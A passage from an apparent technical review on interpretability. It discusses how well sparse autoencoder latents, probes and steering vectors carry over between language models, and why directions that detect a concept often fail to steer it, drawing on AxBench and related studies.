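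Two latents therefore need to be active together and to write directions that have similar effects on the later layers. Two latents matched only on activity could be interchangeable as detectors but have unrelated effects on the output. Real models aren't linear, so the formula is an approximation for small changes.

### Feature splitting

A large dictionary often splits something that a smaller one covers with a single latent into several latents, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for happy reviews, while a larger one might have separate latents for happy film reviews and happy restaurant reviews. Splitting can also happen within a single dictionary. Ognev and colleagues found one with two latents that both detect the word "United".

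One-to-one matching works badly when a latent splits like this. Suppose the film latent carries 70% of the original latent's energy (its average squared activity) and the restaurant latent carries the other 30%. By a result from Suvorikova and colleagues, their activation similarities to the original are $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. A one-to-one rule would match the film latent to the original and leave the restaurant latent unmatched. If the original split into ten equal parts, each would have a similarity of only 0.32, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject them all, even though together they reproduce the original exactly.

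Optimal transport allows partial matches. In the version that Suvorikova and colleagues use, each latent has a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy. Moving a unit of mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ adds $2(1-\rho_{jk})$ to a total. The method moves all the mass from one dictionary to the other in the way that minimizes this total plus a small penalty, which makes the solution unique and smooth. In the example, it sends 70% of the original's mass to the film latent and 30% to the restaurant latent. The shares are less tidy in a full dictionary, where thousands of latents could receive the same mass.

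Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, apply transport within each pair of latents instead. They describe a latent by the contexts that activate it most, and measure how far one latent's contexts must move to match the other's. Two latents can count as similar even if they are active on different sentences, as long as those sentences have similar activations. They developed the method for matching layers of one model, so its accuracy across models would have to be tested separately.

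### Two SAEs trained on one model

Matching should be easiest when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and that of any latent there was at least 0.7, meaning the two vectors were at most about 46 degrees apart.

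The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Requiring one-to-one matches hardly changed which latents had a partner. In a control test on the randomly initialised GPT-2, the same procedure found very few stable latents over a wide range of thresholds. The stable latents therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, and aren't just a product of SAE training.

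Unstable latents matter less to the model. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned surface details such as capital letters or word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents of each kind from the reconstructions, with four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones.

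An unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the model. Suppose a model represents several closely related properties in a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. None of their directions would match, but both SAEs would cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They planted 80 unrestricted features and confined 20 more to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

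GPT-2 shows signs of the same thing. The subspace that best fitted the unstable directions from one SAE also fitted those from another SAE well. But the effective dimension of these directions was about 60% of that of GPT-2's activation space, so this result is much looser than recovering a plane. The paper presents it as evidence for one cause of instability, not as an explanation for every unstable latent. Where that cause applies, the target model may have a source latent's information even if no single latent in the target's SAE matches it, because several may represent the information jointly.

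The training method accounts for some of the instability. Two of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAE designs explained the same share of the variance, 90.2%, but one had 11.8% unstable latents and the other 3.8%. More training helped, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspected that the encoder contributed to the instability because it estimates the active latents in a single step. They replaced it with a separate optimisation for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was 17.6% higher than the average for six standard SAE designs, and the similarity between latent activities was 35.9% higher. A failure to match features between two models may therefore be due to the SAEs as much as to the models.

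### A base model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models begin with the same axes, and a researcher can run the base model's SAE on the fine-tuned model without a map. Features can still drift during training if a direction rotates or a latent becomes active on different text. Chen and colleagues cite a paper by Kissane and colleagues (2024) that reached the conclusion in its title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*.

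Ognev and colleagues tested a looser kind of transfer. They froze a shared dictionary built from four base models, including Llama-3.2-1B, then trained a new encoder and decoder to connect Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, to it. This setup explained as much of the variance as an SAE built for the instruct model alone (a ratio of 1.006). The median correlation between a latent's activity in the instruct model and in the base models was 0.79, about the same as among the base models themselves.

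The result shows that the old list of latents still suffices, but it doesn't show that each direction stayed in place, because the new encoder and decoder could have compensated for any drift. The text also came from educational web pages, where behaviour that instruction training adds, such as refusing a harmful request, would rarely appear. The test therefore provides little evidence about the features that a safety monitor would need most.

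### Smaller and larger models in one family

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from models of different sizes, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and from different versions of Gemma and Llama. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which one latent was matched to several others.

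Lan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining pairs of latents were arranged similarly in the two models. One of their measures computes the distances between decoder directions within each SAE, then correlates the two sets. Rotating either model's space doesn't change the result. Compared with random pairings of the latents, the scores were high for the middle layers of several model pairs. Latents that are active on the same text therefore also tend to have similar neighbours in decoder space. But filtering out the punctuation and padding pairs raised the scores considerably, so the scores describe the latents that matched well and don't estimate what fraction of an SAE's latents have a counterpart in the other model.

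Chen and colleagues carried whole dictionaries from a smaller model to a larger one using the two maps described in the previous section. Their method takes an activation from the large model, maps it down, runs the small model's SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Since the maps are affine, these steps collapse into a single new SAE for the large model. If activations are row vectors, $P_{\downarrow}$ and $P_{\uparrow}$ are the maps' matrices and $b_{\downarrow}$ and $b_{\uparrow}$ their offsets, its weights are

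$$W_e' = P_{\downarrow}W_e, \quad b_e' = b_{\downarrow}W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_dP_{\uparrow}, \quad b_d' = b_dP_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}.$$

The downward map transfers the encoder and the upward map transfers the decoder, so a transferred latent can still detect its feature but write a poor direction, or write a good direction but detect its feature poorly.

The transferred SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model. Those transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because of the difference in width, which also limited the translated activations in the previous section.

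Transferred SAEs worked better as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160m, starting either from random weights or from an SAE transferred from Pythia-70m. The transferred SAE needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, counting the computation used to fit the maps between the models but not to collect the activations. Its latents also rotated less during training, which suggests that many had started close to their final directions. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

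### Which features survive a change of size?

Chen and colleagues then looked at which latents carried over well from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 medium. They had another language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning. For example, "The acting was sharp, funny and warm" might become "The soup was cold, salty and thin". A latent for commas in a list would be active on both sentences, while a latent for praise would be active only on the first. They classified latents that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic.

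Chen and colleagues measure transfer by multiplying a latent's activity at each token by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next word, then correlating this product between the two models over many tokens. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents varied more, making up most of both the best and the worst transfers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use much of its extra width for more specific meanings, while keeping similar mechanisms for sentence structure.

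This division is rough, as they acknowledge. "Semantic" includes every latent that wasn't active on all the rewrites, so a latent for a particular word fragment would count as semantic. Such latents were often unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, and they may account for some of the poor transfers. The rule also favours frequently active latents, whose correlations are easier to estimate.

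Even a latent that keeps its role after transfer can gain another. Chen and colleagues found one in the smallest GPT-2 that makes an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) attend more to the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the latent did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another, and they couldn't explain why. An edit using this latent could therefore have an unexpected side effect.

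### Models from different families

The hardest case involves models with different developers, training data and tokenizers. Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and matched each latent with the most correlated latent in another model's SAE. This rule is looser than one-to-one matching because several latents could share a partner. Even so, the median correlation was only 0.43 to 0.45, depending on the text sample, and 35% of latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.5.

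Matching the models' raw coordinates in the same way, without any SAE, gave a median of 0.14, so the SAEs did find structure that isn't apparent in the coordinates. When Ognev and colleagues matched two Qwen SAEs that differed only in their random seed, the median was 0.77. Retraining an SAE on the same model therefore lowers the median from 1 to 0.77, and changing the model as well lowers it to about 0.45. The seed comparison used one pair of SAEs, so 0.77 is only a rough guide to the best that this kind of matching can do.

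### One dictionary for four models

If much of the mismatch comes from arbitrary choices in SAE training, making those choices once for all the models should reduce it. SharedSAE does this by selecting the active latents jointly across the models from one common set.

During training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four half of the time, which lets the finished dictionary work with a single model. Each decoder also has to reconstruct its own model's activation from the other models' latent activities, after a correction for scale. This cross-reconstruction loss pushes each latent to mean the same thing in all four models. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, on 3.9 million matched positions. They took the activations from about 85% of the way through each model.

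Sharing reduced accuracy only slightly. With latents selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, or 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by separate SAEs. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the models predicted the next token almost as well as with reconstructions from separate SAEs.

The median correlation between models for the same latent was 0.785, or 1.8 times the 0.43 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching separate SAEs. It was also slightly higher than the 0.77 for two separate SAEs on one model. At an average token, 128 latents were selected independently for each model, and 59 of them were common to all four, compared with about three expected by chance. Those 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance, although they were less than half of each model's selection.

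Good descriptions of latents also carried over between models. Ognev and colleagues wrote automatic descriptions for 100 latents and scored their clarity in each model from 0 to 1. Only 17% of the latents had a description that scored at least 0.9 in any model. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models, including the ones where they had reached 0.9. In a separate test, the researchers described 90 latents using each model's own top examples, without seeing the other models' descriptions. For 88 of the latents, all four descriptions gave the same concept. Most of the 90 came from widely used, well-correlated latents, so descriptions would probably match less often in a random sample.

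Clarity scores for the same latent correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for whether changing the latent had the described effect correlated at only 0.37. A latent can apparently represent the same concept in two models even though changing it affects them differently.

### Discovered or imposed?

SharedSAE's training rewards the agreement that Ognev and colleagues then measure. Choosing latents jointly makes the selections similar across models, and the cross-reconstruction loss makes the latents' activities correlate. The method could therefore be forcing the high agreement. Descriptions weren't part of the training objective, but they depend on which texts activate a latent, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

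In a smaller, earlier version of the experiment, removing the cross-reconstruction loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Much of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on that loss, though the joint choice was still in place. The share of variance that one model's latents could explain in another fell much further, from 0.60 to 0.04. Latents can rise and fall together in two models without one model's decoder being able to use the other's values.

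Ognev and colleagues also looked for latents specific to one model. They took 66 that only one model seemed to use and that showed little or no correlation between models, and measured the encoders' responses before any selection of active latents. Of these, 41 were shared and one was weakly shared. The other 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in only one model, which was Gemma for 21 of them. This method avoids the effect of joint selection on the measurement, but the encoders were still trained with joint selection.

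Two other tests are less informative. On Wikipedia, which SharedSAE hadn't been trained on, the median correlation was still 0.72, and the paper concludes that sharedness comes from the models and not from the training text. The result does show that the encoders hadn't just memorised one collection of text, but training had still pushed those encoders to agree with each other. The other test used three artificial models with 512 known concepts planted in them. A shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separately matched SAEs did. So forcing latents to be shared does no harm when the concepts are shared, but the test can't show how many concepts real models share.

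The decoder directions give weaker support. For latents that all four models used, Ognev and colleagues measured the distances between directions within each model and compared them across models, following Lan and colleagues. The correlation was 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. The models are much more alike in when a latent is active than in where its direction lies relative to the others.

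Adding a model after training is a harder test, because the dictionary can no longer adapt to it. Ognev and colleagues left out each of four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and then fitted an encoder and decoder for the missing one. These explained 97 to 98% as much variance as the model's own SAE, and the added model's latents correlated with the others' as strongly as if it had been included from the start. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, was also added without loss. But the new encoder still learns from latents selected using the original models, so this training could account for some of the agreement.

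The best evidence against imposition comes from a method that Ognev and colleagues included only as a baseline. They left Gemma out of the dictionary, then mapped its activations into Qwen's space with ridge regression and ran them through Qwen's encoder. The regression uses only activations and has no information about the latents, so it can't teach Gemma to agree on them. The median correlation with the remaining models was still 0.72, compared with 0.785 for a fitted encoder and decoder. Most of the agreement must therefore already exist in Gemma's activations, in a form that a linear map can reach. (A Procrustes map did worse here, unlike in Puri and colleagues' comparison.)

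Reconstruction degraded far more. Using Qwen's decoder and mapping the result back to Gemma's space explained only 69% as much variance as Gemma's own SAE, compared with 98% for the fitted pair. Some of that loss comes from mapping the activation twice, and reconstruction isn't the same as steering. Still, a simple map was nearly enough to tell when Qwen's latents should be active in Gemma, but much less adequate for writing them back into Gemma's activations.

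## Why can a direction that detects a concept fail to change it?

Ognev and colleagues mapped Gemma's activations into Qwen's space and found that the map was much better at detecting Qwen's latents than at writing them back. The map may be only part of the reason. Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the one that best changes it, so a direction that works for monitoring can fail for intervention.

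### The best detector

Suppose that a model's activations for happy reviews follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_1$, and those for sad reviews follow one with mean $\mu_0$. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how reviews of the same sentiment differ from one another, for example in length or topic. The best score for telling the classes apart is the ratio between an activation's probability density among happy reviews and its density among sad ones. No other score has a higher AUROC. With $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the logarithm of this ratio is

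$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)} = \Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}.$$

The quadratic terms cancel because the covariances are equal, so the best detector is a linear probe with direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker point out that logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, approaches the same direction for classes like these given enough data.

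The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ shows where the two classes differ. A detector must also account for everything else that varies, so it may put weight on coordinates that contain no trace of the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best detector is (1, −1), which gives both channels weights of equal magnitude although only the first contains the signal.

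Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists against treating classifier weights as a map of where brain activity occurs. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. Steering with a probe's weights carries a similar risk, because it edits the model wherever the weights are large.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first rises with sentiment and with the length of the review, and the second rises with length only. The mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then

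$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

A probe's overall scale doesn't affect its AUROC, so we can write the detector as (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from the mean difference. The negative weight corrects for length. If a review has a high first coordinate only because it is long, its second coordinate will also be high, and the subtraction removes most of the excess.

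For Gaussian classes, the AUROC of any direction $w$ is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{w^{\top}\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fraction inside is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in units of the spread within a class. It is 1 for the mean difference, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. For the detector it is 1/0.6, or 1.67, which gives 0.88.

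The angle can be larger. In a Gaussian example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes again differ only in the first channel, but the best detector is (1, 2), about 63 degrees from the mean difference, with most of its weight on the channel that has no information about the class. If all coordinates had the same variance and no correlation, $\Sigma$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the angle would be zero. This must be approximately true in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, where Tigges and colleagues found that the detector and the mean difference point in nearly the same direction.

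Multiplying the detector by the covariance reverses the correction. Here, $\Sigma$ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference again. The covariance $\Sigma_h$ of all the activations, regardless of class, works too. If a fraction $\pi$ of the texts are happy, then

$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is just a number, so someone with an ideal probe and a set of unlabelled activations can recover the direction of the mean difference.

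Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually have fewer labelled examples than that, so the estimated covariance has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the covariance, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the worked example, $\lambda = 1$ gives the direction (1, −0.4), which is about 22 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.84. Varying $\lambda$ lets us search for the best probe and the best steering direction along one path. In all six combinations of model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

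### What an edit changes

If the activations of happy and sad reviews differ only by a shift, using the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ as a steering vector gives the activations of sad reviews exactly the same distribution as those of happy ones. Anything later layers compute from an edited activation alone then has the same distribution as for a happy review. The edit may still not have its full effect, because later layers also use activations at earlier tokens, which still come from a sad review.

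Scaled to unit norm, the detector is (0.78, −0.62). Adding it raises the first coordinate by 0.78, compared with 1 for the mean difference, and lowers the length coordinate by 0.62. If later layers take sentiment from the first coordinate, the edit has 78% of the intended effect and also causes an unwanted change in length. In Haufe and colleagues' Gaussian example, a unit-norm edit along the detector would have only 45% of the intended effect.

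Researchers would miss this problem if they checked only the probe's score, $w^{\top}h$. An edit along the detector raises that score more than any other edit of the same length, whatever it does to sentiment. Here it raises the score by 1.28, compared with 1.00 for the edit along the mean difference. A rising probe score is therefore poor evidence that steering has worked, and researchers need to measure the output.

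The mean difference isn't guaranteed to be the best steering vector either, because it depends only on the activations, while the effect of an edit depends on the later layers. For a small edit $v$, the change in the behaviour of interest is roughly $g^{\top}v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that behaviour with respect to the activation. The side effect is roughly proportional to $v^{\top}Fv$, where $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on neutral text are to edits in each direction. The edit with the largest effect for a given side effect is

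$$v \propto F^{-1}g.$$

This has the same form as the detector $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, but $\Sigma$ and $\Delta\mu$ describe the data at one layer, while $F$ and $g$ describe the rest of the network. Training may bring the two directions close together, since it can reward a network for using the information it represents, but the formulas don't guarantee this.

### Two rules for carrying a direction

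Probes and steering vectors also need different rules for transfer to another model. Sadeghi and Becker derive both rules from the affine map $h_B \approx M_{A\to B}h_A + b$.

A steering vector is a change in the activation. If A's activation moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the corresponding point in B moves by

$$M_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta) + b - (M_{A\to B}h_A + b) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta.$$

The offset cancels, and the steering vector goes forward through the map. A probe, by contrast, turns an activation into a number. To use A's probe in B, one has to translate B's activation back into A's space and score it there:

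$$w_A^{\top}h_A \approx w_A^{\top}(M_{B\to A}h_B + b') = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)^{\top}h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The probe is therefore carried by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant doesn't affect AUROC.

Suppose B doubles the first coordinate of the worked example and halves the second, so the forward map is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and the reverse map is $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$. The steering vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and the probe (1, −0.8) becomes (0.5, −1.6). The new probe gives every review the same score in B as the old one did in A, so the AUROC stays at 0.88.

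Sending the probe forward would give (2, −0.4). In A's coordinates, this probe computes $4h_1 - 0.2h_2$, which almost completely removes the correction for length. The AUROC drops to 0.77, barely better than the mean difference, even though the map is perfect. The same mistake is possible with steering vectors. A vector of (1, 1) should become (2, 0.5), but the probe rule would turn it into (0.5, 2), which is 62 degrees away from the correct direction.

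The two rules give the same result for a rotation, because its transpose is its inverse. The choice of rule therefore matters when matching models with a general linear map, but not with the Procrustes method. The formulas that Chen and colleagues used to transfer whole SAEs follow the same two rules, with the encoder transformed like a probe and the decoder like a steering vector.

If the map is exact and invertible, neither tool loses anything. Let $M$ be the forward matrix. B's mean difference is then $M\Delta\mu$ and its covariance is $M\Sigma M^{\top}$, so B's own best detector is

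$$(M\Sigma M^{\top})^{-1}M\Delta\mu = (M^{-1})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

which is exactly what the probe rule produces. The carried steering vector is likewise B's own mean difference. So if probes and steering vectors survive a transfer to different degrees, even though each followed the correct rule, the cause must be something that the map fails to capture.

### What a lossy map can lose

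Linear maps lose much of the variance even between well-matched models, as Kim and colleagues' screen showed. How this affects monitoring and intervention depends on which part of the variance is lost.

A concept can appear twice in an activation. Suppose that in both model A and model B, happy reviews average (1, 1) and sad ones average (−1, −1), with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. A probe that adds the coordinates has an AUROC of 0.98 in either model, but B's later layers use only the first coordinate. Suppose also that the maps from A to B and from B to A preserve the second coordinate and lose the first.

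The carried probe becomes (0, 1). It has lost half of its evidence, but its AUROC is still 0.92, so it keeps 88% of the native probe's above-chance performance. The carried steering vector, (0, 2), has no effect at any strength because it changes only the coordinate that B's later layers don't use. B's own mean difference, (2, 2), would have worked. A finer map that preserved both coordinates would fully restore steering and raise the probe's AUROC to 0.98, which is the pattern that the hypothesis about monitoring and intervention predicts.

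A transferred direction can still detect a concept it fails to change because a probe can use any remaining trace of the concept, while steering works only through the particular trace that later layers use. The map between networks could plausibly lose that trace. Ridge regression most strongly shrinks the source directions that vary least in the text used to fit the map, so a coordinate that ordinary web text seldom activates may nearly disappear, even if it is important for the behaviour.

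This argument depends on which coordinate the maps preserve. If they preserved the first and lost the second, the carried probe would again reach 0.92, but the carried vector would be (2, 0) and would change sentiment as much as B's own vector. It could also have a smaller side effect than B's own vector if the second coordinate influenced anything else.

Lossy maps can also harm reading more than steering. In the earlier example, the mean difference was (1, 0) and the second coordinate served only to correct for length. A map that lost this coordinate would preserve the steering vector exactly but reduce the probe to (1, 0). The probe's AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.76, leaving about two thirds of its above-chance performance. Many probes probably rely on such corrections, so there is no general rule that reading transfers better. Reading transfers better when the concept leaves several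 traces and the later layers use few of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models meet these conditions.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

A good deal of evidence shows that, within a single model, a direction can detect a concept well but steer it poorly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods on both tasks. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, with 144 generated training texts per concept, half of them containing the concept. The test texts for detection included difficult negatives, such as passages that use a related word in another sense.

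To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each method's vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall. They used half of the instructions to choose the strength of the edit for each method and concept, then scored the answers to the other half.

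| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. Both steer far worse than prompting, which means asking the model in words to include the concept. ReFT-r1 is a single vector trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce it. It detects about as well as the mean difference and the probe and steers much better, so a direction can do both well if it is trained for both.

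Its two SAE rows are a more direct test of whether better detection improves steering. Choosing the latent that best separated the training texts, instead of the one whose label matched the concept, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

AxBench doesn't confirm one part of the Gaussian argument, the prediction that a well-trained probe should detect a concept better than the mean difference does. The task differs from the idealised one in several ways. For example, the probe learns from labels on individual tokens, although a text that contains a concept may express it in only a few of them. The steering comparison also doesn't separately measure side effects, so only the fluency and relevance ratings penalise an edit that disrupts the model.

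### Latents that detect a word and latents that produce one

SAE latents that detect a concept well can still steer poorly, which *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes to what later layers do with the latent. Some latents mainly represent what the model has just read, and others mainly affect what it writes next. The noise correction in a probe's weights doesn't explain the poor steering here, because steering with a latent uses its decoder direction, not its encoder.

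To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, after the usual normalisation. The 20 tokens with the highest scores serve as a description of the latent. Its input score is the fraction of the tokens that activate it most strongly which are also among these 20. The output score tests causation. They give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest, and compute

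$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by the amplification.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using published SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between them, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both.

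One latent from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is strongly active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it heavily after the words "She saw a", the model repeated "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The edit changed the word the model was continuing from, but didn't make the model write "primary". A latent from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its 20 tokens were forms of "hair". Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

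Latents that scored highly on both measures tended to behave like the "primary" latent. One latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses", so even a high output score doesn't ensure the intended word will appear.

Removing latents with low output scores made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues counted how often any of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size did not produce this gain. In later layers alone, filtering raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1–1.4, so the score does more than pick out late layers. But the result is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

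AxBench provides a more independent test because its ratings come from another model. On the larger Gemma, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.630 and 0.401 for ReFT-r1. Arad and colleagues describe the filtered scores as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing them with the SAE scores published by Wu and colleagues, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered run scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved the scores by 86% and 21%. Filtering raises the average by dropping concepts whose latents steer badly, so the filtered scores cover only the remaining concepts, while the other methods' scores cover all of them.

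Selecting latents by activity can also miss ones that would work for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Other latents, whose directions were similar to a probe's, steered about as well as those. The paper connects this with feature splitting, because the best detector may cover only one part of the concept.

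### Do clearer latents steer better?

Researchers often choose a latent for its clear description, which usually comes from the texts that activate it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this clarity predicts steering performance. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering with the AxBench procedure, using 100 latents per SAE.

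Kendall's tau between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. A tau of 0.298 means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or slightly negative among those with more than 500 latents active per token. These figures compare whole SAEs, and the relationship could be stronger or weaker among the latents within one.

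Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them raised or lowered the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This measure does not use the latent's description. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.233 when they selected by Arad and colleagues' output score, and the order was the same in the other two models. The new method's scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

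Interpretability had almost no correlation with the percentage improvement from this selection (a tau of −0.07), so more interpretable SAEs didn't tend to gain more from it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes for the most effective latents, but their measurement doesn't show how interpretability relates to the selected latents' final steering scores.

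A single latent can both detect a concept and change the model's output. Templeton and colleagues reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, that responded to a concept in text and images and pushed the model's output towards it when amplified. But they chose their detailed examples for having straightforward interpretations, so the examples can't show how common such latents are.

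Two latents from different models that are matched on their activity may still differ in their effects, because one represents a word just read and the other promotes a word to come, especially if they come from layers at different stages of processing. This may help explain why SharedSAE's latents agreed between models much more closely in clarity than in how well they steered. The output score needs only one pass through the model per latent and no labelled text, so it would be easy to recompute in the target model before using a transferred latent to steer.

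## How well do steering directions carry over to another model?

A steering vector built in one model and translated by a linear map often changes another model's behaviour in the intended way. Most of the evidence comes from models in the same family, where researchers can save compute by building a vector in a small model and using it in a larger one. It is much less clear how closely a transferred vector matches one built in the target model. Many experiments measure whether steering works, but not how strong the effect is or how it affects the model's other behaviour.

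### From small models to larger relatives

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred mean-difference steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. They fitted an affine map between layers at similar relative depth, using ten million tokens of general text for base models and adding chat data for instruction-tuned ones. In one example, a dog vector from the smaller model changed how the larger model continued a sentence, so that it mentioned a dog-catcher instead of a new religion.

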